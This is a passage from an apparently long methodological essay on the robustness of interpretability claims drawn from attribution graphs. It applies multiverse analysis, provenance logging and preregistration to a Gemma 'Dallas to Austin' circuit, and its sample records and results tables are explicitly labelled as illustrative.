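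Suppose an analyst of the red-card data considers three sets of control variables, two statistical models and two rules for excluding players. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. A histogram of the 12 estimates shows how much they vary, but, as *Assessing the Robustness of Mediation Analysis Results Using Multiverse Analysis* explains, it doesn't show which decision caused the variation. A specification curve shows this by sorting the estimates from lowest to highest and marking under each one the options that produced it. If the four lowest estimates all come from analyses that control for league and club, a reader can see this at once.

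Parekh's pruning experiments in *CIRCUS* were a small multiverse analysis of this type, but they varied only the thresholds. Ajay Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* covers far more choices, but for the older kind of circuit. Mahale studied GPT-2 Small on the John and Mary task, used only options from published work, and registered the plan before the main run. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate it and how large it is.

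Of 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The commonest statement, a large circuit mainly in the early layers, came from 41% of these. The next, a small circuit mainly in the late layers, came from 28%. Mahale summarises the disagreement as a flip rate, the share of all pairs of specifications that give different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*c*) × (*n*(*c*) − 1) / (*N* × (*N* − 1))

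Here *N* is the number of specifications and *n*(*c*) is the number that give statement *c*. If eight of ten specifications gave one statement and two gave another, the statements would differ in 16 of the 45 pairs, so *F* would be 0.36.

| Held constant | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 |
| Random seed | 0.73 |
| Way of scoring the circuit | 0.59 |
| Circuit size | 0.27 |
| Circuit size, with statements about layers only | 0.27 |

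Most of the disagreement disappears when the circuits are the same size, so the headline figure of 0.73 mostly reflects differences between large and small circuits. The flip rate among circuits of the same size averages 0.27, but it varies with size. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, while at each of the smaller sizes, the only ones a person could hope to read, the flip rate was between 0.34 and 0.58.

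The 41% also isn't an estimate of how many analysts would make that statement, because the results overrepresent one method of scoring circuits. That method kept nearly all of its specifications while another lost 78%, so it supplied 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

### The objection that the list is also a choice

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that someone has to choose which analyses to include, and poor choices can distort the result. Suppose ten sound analyses all find an effect, and the analyst adds ten that leave out an essential variable and find nothing. The effect now appears in only half of the analyses, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. *The Comet Toolbox*, on software for multiverse analyses of brain networks, describes this risk and acknowledges that building and interpreting a multiverse both involve further choices. Analysts usually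 assume that every procedure they include is correct, an assumption that *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states explicitly. The reversed brain maps show that analysts sometimes use incorrect procedures.

One approach is to require analysts to justify the analysis options they list. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* describes a form in which the analyst marks each option as defensible or indefensible and can give a reason. Theory can also rule out some options. For causal questions, *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* suggests drawing a diagram of which variables affect which others, so that the analyst controls for common causes but not for steps between the cause and its effect.

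Mahale's rule of using only published options makes it harder to invent convenient ones, but publication is a weak guarantee of quality. One of the seven published search objectives crashed every time on the software library's own standard task. The rule also excluded any method that the library doesn't include. Mahale calls the flip rate a lower bound for this reason, but adding options would lower the rate if nearly all of them gave the most common statement.

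Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend testing each procedure on simulated data for which the right answer is known. This is probably the best way to remove bad options, and circuit researchers can do something similar with hand-built networks. For the options that remain, reporting which choices change the answer seems more useful than reporting what share of the analyses agree, because the share depends on how many variants of each method happen to be included. A reader who learns that the effect vanishes only with controls for league and club can decide whether those controls make sense.

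### Recorded histories of an analysis

A multiverse analysis covers what an analyst could have done, while researchers who study visual analysis software have worked on recording what the analyst actually did, which they call analytic provenance. The analysts they study explore data on a screen by clicking, filtering and grouping, much as someone does with an attribution graph.

*Helping Users Recall Their Reasoning Process* (Lipford, Stukes and colleagues, 2010) tested how well analysts remember their own work. Ten people from the financial industry spent 20 minutes looking for suspicious bank transfers with a program called WireVis, and the researchers interviewed them immediately afterwards. The analysts usually remembered their general strategy, such as looking for accounts that combined "Mexico" with "Pharmaceuticals". But of their 27 descriptions of the steps that led to a finding,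 only one was fully correct, 21 were partly correct and five were wrong. One analyst remembered a spike in a chart but forgot the odd combination of three keywords that had led her to it.

The analysts also tended to leave out dead ends, though they had no apparent reason to hide them. A published account that goes straight from the graph to the mechanism may therefore be written honestly from incomplete memory. In a second study, Lipford and colleagues found that people remembered more, especially about their reasons, when they could look at a visual record of their actions.

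Dou, Jeong and colleagues, in *Recovering Reasoning Process From User Interactions*, tested whether other people could reconstruct an analysis from a log of the analyst's actions. The program, WireVis, had logged every action that changed the display, with the time, but not the analysts' reasons. Four students who knew the program but had no training in fraud detection examined the logs of ten analysts. They correctly identified 60% of the strategies, 60% of the methods and 79% of the findings, apart from a few low-level types of finding. They took about 13 minutes per analyst.

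This is encouraging, but the test was fairly lenient. A finding counted as correct if the student noticed that the analyst had made a decision, even if the student didn't know what the decision was. The analysts' strategies also fell into only three main categories, and the researchers don't report how well someone could have guessed the strategies without a log.

Other systems make the analysis reusable. VisTrails automatically records an analyst's workflow so that the analyst can resume or share it, according to *Learning and Anticipating Future Actions During Exploratory Data Analysis* (2018). *ProvenanceWidgets* (2024) describes Trrack, an open-source library that captures a complete history and can replay it. *A Graphical Workflow Exploration Environment For Visual Analytics* (2022) describes a system that turns the analysis log into a script that runs on new data.

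A replay shows which features an analyst grouped, but a colleague still has to infer why. Some programs, such as Aruvi, ask analysts to diagram their reasoning while they work. Dou and colleagues expect the diagram to capture the reasoning better than a log, but they suspect that keeping the diagram up to date is tiring and guess that the best solution is somewhere between the two.

Records can also help the analysts themselves. In *Utilizing Provenance as an Attribute for Visual Data Analysis* (2025), 16 people could see how often and how recently they had looked at each part of their data. They used this information to answer questions about their own analyses, and the answers sometimes surprised them.

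### What carries over to attribution graphs

Attribution graphs suit multiverse analysis better than brain scans do in one respect, because anyone can recompute a graph for an open model under different software settings with little effort or expense. Researchers can also use programs like Patel and colleagues' to vary the groups without hiring more annotators, though these programs can't show how much human annotators would disagree.

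Explanations from attribution graphs are harder to combine than brain maps. Every brain map has a score for the same points, so researchers can average 60 of them, but they can't average "Haiku finds Texas first" and "Haiku goes straight from Dallas to Austin". The analyst has to break the explanation into questions that can be answered for every graph, such as whether it has a Texas step. The amount of disagreement then depends on how detailed the questions are. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the flip rate was 0.40 for the least detailed type of statement, which had two possible versions, and 0.77 for the most detailed, which had 12.

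The teams that analysed the brain scans and the red-card data also got their questions from the organisers. People who explore an attribution graph often decide what to ask after seeing it, so they can also reach different conclusions by asking different questions.

The red-card analysts had only records of past matches, so they couldn't run experiments to settle whether the referees were biased. Researchers who disagree about a mechanism in a language model can at least try to settle it with an intervention.

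The findings about memory probably apply with little change, and the problem may well be worse, because the fraud analysts worked for only 20 minutes on 300 transactions, a much smaller job than interpreting an attribution graph. A log would also show the order of the work. Patel and colleagues note that people often search backwards from the output, and it would be useful to know whether an analyst found the Texas features that way or went looking for them.

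A log of the Gemma graph for Dallas might show, for example, that the analyst first put both occurrences of feature 15589 in the Texas group and later took one out, and whether the removal came before or after the intervention. It would not include the reason unless the analyst had typed it in at the time.

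## What to record and how others could re-run the analysis

Software could save nearly everything an analyst does to an attribution graph, so the analyst would only have to write down what a log leaves out, which is mostly reasons. A record for one published graph could have these fields:

| Field | Software can capture | A person has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Model and transcoder | Exact names and versions | Why this transcoder |
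| Graph settings | Software version, limits on graph size | – |
| Prompt | Exact text, and every prompt for which the analyst opened a graph | The pool, the selection rule, and what went wrong in the failures |
| Target token | The token or tokens | Why, if not the default |
| Pruning thresholds | Final values and others the analyst tried | Why the final ones |
| Nodes kept by hand | The list | The rule for keeping them |
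| Supernodes | Members, including earlier versions | A reason for each group and each exception |
| Labels | The text | Who or what wrote it, and from what evidence |
| Rejected alternatives | Discarded groups and diagrams | Why the analyst rejected them |
| Interventions | Features, layers, strengths, patching method, all results | How the analyst chose the settings |
| Times | When each entry last changed | Which results the analyst had seen by then |

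Exact names matter because "Gemma with circuit-tracer" could mean several setups. Hanna and colleagues list three sets of transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, one per-layer and two cross-layer, and the shortcut "gemma" loads the per-layer set. For models available only through a company's servers, Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, also asks for the date of access, because the company may change the model without changing its name.

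Default settings belong in the record too. Circuit-tracer's command-line tool includes at most 7,500 features in a graph by default, while Birardi and Paulo set a limit of 5,000 for the graphs they made on Neuronpedia. The library uses iterative patching for interventions by default, but Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching for the Dallas swap, so anyone who repeated the swap with the default would be running a different test.

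Analysts need to record who or what wrote each feature label, because Neuronpedia supplies machine-written descriptions of features. A reader who finds a label in a saved graph can't tell whether a person checked it.

If analysts recorded when they made each choice, readers could check claims about the order of the work, such as Lindsey and colleagues' statement that they finalized their groups before running the interventions.

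Analysts could store much of this record in existing files. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* defines the file format for graphs uploaded to the site. Apart from the graph and its saved view, the format requires only a name, the model, and the prompt with its tokens. The thresholds, software version and creation time are optional. The format has no field for the reason behind a group, the author of a label or the settings of an intervention, but analysts can put these in the optional free-text description or add their own entries to the settings. Free text is enough for a human reader, though separate fields would make records easier to compare.

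### A sample record for the Dallas graph

The next table fills in the record for the Gemma graph. The middle column comes from the paper and the link. The right-hand column contains invented examples of what an analyst might have written.

| Field | Published | Illustrative |
|---|---|---|
| Model and transcoder | Gemma-2 2B, CLT with 2.5 million features | Smaller CLT not tried |
| Graph settings | – | Circuit-tracer 0.1, up to 7,500 features |
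| Prompt | "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", to repeat the Haiku result | Four wordings tried, two graphs unreadable |
| Target | – | Ten likeliest tokens (default) |
| Node threshold | 0.6 | Also viewed at 0.8, too many nodes to read |
| Nodes kept by hand | 22 feature nodes, three prompt tokens and the output | Kept if on a strong path to "Austin" |
| "Texas" group | Six nodes on "Dallas", in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20 | Most top passages mention Texas or its cities |
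| Exception | Feature 15589 is in the group on "Dallas" but not on "is" | Left out on "is" because the swap only changes "Dallas" |
| Label | "Texas" | Analyst A, from 20 passages per feature, knowing the prompt |
| Rejected alternative | – | A "say Austin" group, dropped because only one feature fitted |
| Swap | Texas × −4, California × 10, layers 16 to 21, constrained patching | Texas × −2 tried first, "Austin" still the top answer |
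| Result | "Austin" falls from 44% to 9%, "Sacramento" reaches 30% | Same wording as the graph |
| Times | – | Groups final on 12 May at 11:20, first swap at 15:45 |

These short illustrative entries would change how a reader judges the result. If the analyst had tried a factor of −2 and seen little change, the success at −4 would be somewhat weaker evidence than if −4 had been the first attempt. The wording entry would show which of the paper's two prompt versions the swap used.

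A precise record would also prevent small confusions, such as Birardi and Paulo's two different counts of the features in this diagram. The link has 22 feature nodes, but feature 15589 appears twice, so there are 21 distinct features.

The record could also include a score for the diagram. Birardi and Paulo report a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30 for the groups made by people, and 0.83 and 0.53 for the groups made by their program. The program grouped more than 20 times as many features, so its higher scores don't mean that its groups are better.

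### Planning a re-run

Suppose that a second team wants to test the Dallas explanation. They have to start with a claim that could turn out to be false. "Gemma represents Texas" is too vague, since nearly any graph for this prompt will have some feature related to Texas. They could test two more specific claims about prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a Texan city:

- **Texas step:** features for Texas come between the city and "Austin", and replacing them with California features makes the model favour "Sacramento".
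- **Shortcut:** the city also makes "Austin" more likely by a route that bypasses the Texas features.

The team then decides what counts as a pass. For the Texas step, the diagram must have a path from the city through a Texas group to "Austin", and the swap must raise "Sacramento" by more than each of three matched controls does. A fall in "Austin" would be a poor test, because many kinds of disruption can make a correct answer less likely. Birardi and Paulo found that, in three of their four topics, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, although the random features rarely produced the intended new answer.

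For the shortcut, the diagram must have a path from the city to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas group. When the Texas group is switched off, inhibiting the city features must also lower "Austin" by more than inhibiting any control does.

The team also needs a rule for when to keep a claim. *Explanation Multiplicity* proposes that evidence is good enough to file with a regulator only if at least 95%, 90% or 80% of specifications produce the most common statement, depending on how much disagreement the regulator accepts. However, a claim can reach 80% overall even if it passes only 40% of the time with one of three groupings, as long as it always passes with the other two. A stricter rule would require 80% under each option separately.

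Finally, the team lists the alternatives it considers defensible:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Node and edge thresholds | 0.6 and 0.99, 0.7 and 0.98, 0.8 and 0.98, 0.9 and 0.95 | 4 |
| Groupings | The published one, Patel and colleagues' program, Birardi and Paulo's program | 3 |
| Labels | The original ones, and new ones by someone who doesn't know the claim | 2 |
| Prompts | Both published Dallas wordings, and the original wording with Houston, El Paso and Lubbock | 5 |

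This gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 120 specifications. The thresholds pair a tight limit on nodes with a loose one on edges and vice versa, so that no graph contains all the others. Parekh tested nine settings of this kind on Gemma. The edges common to all nine graphs exactly matched one of the individual graphs on only 8 of 50 prompts, compared with all 50 when the settings were nested.

The published grouping is the hardest option to repeat because it exists only for one wording and one threshold. Anyone repeating the analysis has to extend the grouping to the other prompts, which requires knowing the original analyst's reasons. Without those reasons, they wouldn't know whether a Texas feature on the last word of the Houston prompt belongs in the Texas group.

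The analysis takes a modest amount of time and money. The team needs only five raw graphs, and Parekh's software took 0.19 seconds to prune a graph under all settings and compare the results. For five graphs, Patel and colleagues' program would cost about $3, and Birardi and Paulo's would take up to two hours on one graphics processor, at 14 to 24 minutes per graph. Grouping by hand is the slowest part. It would take about ten hours if a person spent two hours grouping the largest pruned graph for each prompt and software then removed the nodes that tighter thresholds exclude. The new labels and the interventions would take additional time.

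### Reading the results

Changing the labels doesn't change any number that the software computes, so both sets of labels give the same results on these tests. The 120 specifications therefore contain only 60 different calculations. Suppose that they come out as follows:

| Option | Calculations | Texas step passes | Shortcut passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0.6 and 0.99 | 15 | 13 (87%) | 4 (27%) |
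| Thresholds 0.7 and 0.98 | 15 | 14 (93%) | 6 (40%) |
| Thresholds 0.8 and 0.98 | 15 | 15 (100%) | 8 (53%) |
| Thresholds 0.9 and 0.95 | 15 | 15 (100%) | 9 (60%) |
| Published grouping | 20 | 18 (90%) | 17 (85%) |
| Patel and colleagues' program | 20 | 19 (95%) | 8 (40%) |
| Birardi and Paulo's program | 20 | 20 (100%) | 2 (10%) |
| Dallas, original wording | 12 | 12 (100%) | 8 (67%) |
| Dallas, other wording | 12 | 12 (100%) | 6 (50%) |
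| Houston | 12 | 12 (100%) | 7 (58%) |
| El Paso | 12 | 11 (92%) | 4 (33%) |
| Lubbock | 12 | 10 (83%) | 2 (17%) |
| **All** | **60** | **57 (95%)** | **27 (45%)** |

The Texas step survives because it passes at least 80% of the time under every option. Its three failures all come from the two lowest node thresholds, which suggests that pruning sometimes removed the relevant features. The 95% isn't the probability that the claim is true, since all the calculations share one model, one transcoder and five prompts. Similarly, *Explanation Multiplicity* gives no p-values across specifications, because specifications chosen for a grid aren't independent samples.

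The shortcut result depends on how features are grouped. It passes 17 times out of 20 with the published grouping, so a team that used only that grouping would have thought it solid, but it nearly disappears with Birardi and Paulo's program. This is probably because the published Texas group is small. If it leaves out some Texas features, a path through those features looks like a shortcut. With a larger Texas group, the same path counts as part of the Texas step.

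This result would not prove that Gemma has no shortcut, let alone that Texas is the only route. The team should report that the shortcut depends on the grouping and then test the disputed features separately. If the shortcut disappears when the team also switches off those features, it probably ran through Texas.

### Testing the labels on readers

The two sets of labels need a different test, because labels affect only how people interpret the diagram. The team could find readers who don't know the claim or which labels are the originals, show them the same diagram with either set of labels, and ask them to describe how the model reached its answer.

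If 18 of 20 readers describe a Texas step with the original labels and 17 of 20 do so with the new ones, the claim holds up under relabelling. If only six did so with the new labels, readers would have been persuaded mainly by the words in the diagram's boxes.

Most readers already know that Dallas is in Texas, so they might describe a Texas step whatever the diagram looks like. To check for this, the team could show another 20 readers the diagram with its labels shuffled. If those readers also describe a Texas step, the test is measuring their knowledge of geography.

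### Registering the plan in advance

With a 90% rule, the Texas step would have failed, because it reaches only 83% for Lubbock and 87% at the lowest node threshold. A team that picked its rule after seeing the table could therefore get either answer. Registration prevents this by having the team publish a dated plan with the claims, the rule, the alternatives and the controls before it runs anything.

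*Explanation Multiplicity* is a good example of how to register a plan. Mahale fixed the thresholds for each result on 6 August 2026 and wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, so that he couldn't present either one as a surprise. He logged any departure from the plan in an append-only file, with the date and whether he had already seen the affected result. The paper is dated 12 August, so registering a plan needn't delay a project by months.

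Before locking the plan, he also disclosed that a small trial had shown some ways of scoring circuits would lose far more specifications than others. Researchers using Vaccaro's template similarly report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Someone who tried 15 prompts before registering one hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but may have chosen it because it gave the expected result.

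Registration is most useful when the result is unexpected. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports a result opposite to the one predicted for a geometric property of features in Gemma. The hypotheses, the decision rule and the analysis were public and frozen before anyone looked at the measurements, so the researchers could not have changed the analysis until they got something surprising. The paper goes a bit far in claiming that registration makes the result trustworthy, because a registered study can still use a bad measure.

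Evidence from other fields is encouraging but indirect. Vaccaro cites findings that registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. Registration could produce this pattern by reducing selective reporting, but researchers may also register different kinds of studies.

Quick experiments make the problem worse, because a researcher can try many versions in an afternoon. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, people's tendency to adjust an estimate towards a number they have just seen. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Attribution graphs for small models are also quick to produce, and an analyst can discard one without leaving a record.

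### Keeping exploration separate

Analysts can still explore without a plan and try any prompt, threshold or grouping, as long as they don't count the graphs that suggested a claim as independent tests of it.

In the re-run, both Dallas prompts are exploratory because researchers had already published their graphs. The other three are a fair test if nobody on the team has opened their graphs. For those three, the Texas step passes in 33 of the 36 calculations (92%) and the shortcut in 13 (36%), so the conclusions are the same. If the Texas step had passed only for Dallas, the team would have learned that the original diagram was real but unusual.

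The same applies to intervention settings, which the team can choose using a prompt outside the five. The team can still explore further after the main test, as long as it reports the extra results separately. For instance, an unexpected pattern in the Lubbock graphs would be a reason to test other small cities.

### Objections

The most common complaint would probably be that keeping records slows down exploratory work. Interpretability researchers open many graphs that lead nowhere, and someone who has to justify each click will try fewer odd ideas. Analysts therefore shouldn't have to give reasons while they explore. The software can save the thresholds and groups automatically, and the analyst can write a paragraph when publishing a diagram. Writing it takes a few minutes, while reading the graph can take up to two hours. But the analyst should write it soon after the analysis, since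 people remember their own steps badly.

A form also can't cover choices that nobody has noticed, such as the tie-breaking rule that undid one of Sheng and Fu's main results. Software can help by saving every setting, including those the analyst never changed. A better check is to ask a colleague to redo the graph using only the record, because every question they have to ask points to a missing entry.

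Checklists catch some of the remaining problems. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) uses lists of pass-or-fail questions to evaluate interpretability research, including whether the main choices are justified and the conclusions match the results. In one example, a project's documentation included the claim that a circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, even though the circuit did worse than a random one. But a checklist doesn't help with choices its writers overlooked either.

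Closed models are a harder problem because outsiders can't recompute a Haiku graph. But if Anthropic released the unpruned graph for a prompt, along with the passages for each feature, outsiders could vary the thresholds, groups and labels. In the example above, that would cover 24 of the 120 specifications for each prompt released. Outsiders still couldn't run interventions or try new prompts. They could register a list of these for Anthropic to run, and Anthropic could publish every result, but readers would have to trust the company to run them properly.

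The most serious objection is that all 120 specifications could be wrong in the same way. They all hold the attention patterns fixed and use the same transcoder, and transcoders can distort a mechanism, as they may do for addition. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also warn that error nodes often block the important paths. Changing the threshold or the labels doesn't fix any of these problems, so agreement between the specifications could make a shared mistake look like a solid result.

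Varying more of the analyst's choices partly addresses this. Running the analysis with all three public sets of transcoders for Gemma would give 360 specifications. Méloux and colleagues also recommend checking how a circuit changes with the type of intervention instead of relying on a single one. The remaining steps are to state which assumptions every specification shares and to test the claim with a method that doesn't use transcoders.

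A complete record could be too long for most people to read, but only those who want to re-run the analysis need it. Other readers need the claim, the survival rule and the options that changed the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* covers thousands of specifications, but it reports each planned outcome, its decision rule and the result in one four-row table.

### A short record and a full one

How much an analyst should record depends on how people will use the claim. An error in a blog post about an interesting graph may waste some of other researchers' time, but an error could do far more harm if a company uses a graph to argue that a model is safe to release.

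| Item | Exploratory post | Claim used as evidence about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Saved link with all settings | The link and the raw graph before pruning |
| Prompts | Number tried and number unreadable | The pool, the selection rule and every result |
| Groups and labels | Who or what made them, and the main reason | Reasons for each group, a second independent grouping, a label test with readers |
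| Alternatives | One that the analyst tried, and whether the claim held | A registered list and every result |
| Interventions | Settings and number of attempts | Settings chosen on other prompts, matched controls and every result |
| Status | "Exploratory" | A dated plan and a log of changes |
| Shared assumptions | – | A list, and a test by another method |

The short record would fit in a paragraph under the diagram. It would give readers a starting point for checking a claim, though it wouldn't show that the claim is robust.

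The full record is closer to what an audit needs. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and Mahale examined whether circuits could serve as evidence of that logic. He argues that an audit is worth paying for only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. The circuits in his study fell far short of even the 80% rule, though a claim about steps, such as the Texas claim, might do better.

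For safety evidence, someone outside the company should also help choose the alternatives. A company that writes its own list could leave out the grouping under which its claim fails, perhaps without realising it, and then truthfully report that the claim held under every specification listed. If the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism, the record must also include how often the same procedure finds such a mechanism in models known to have one.
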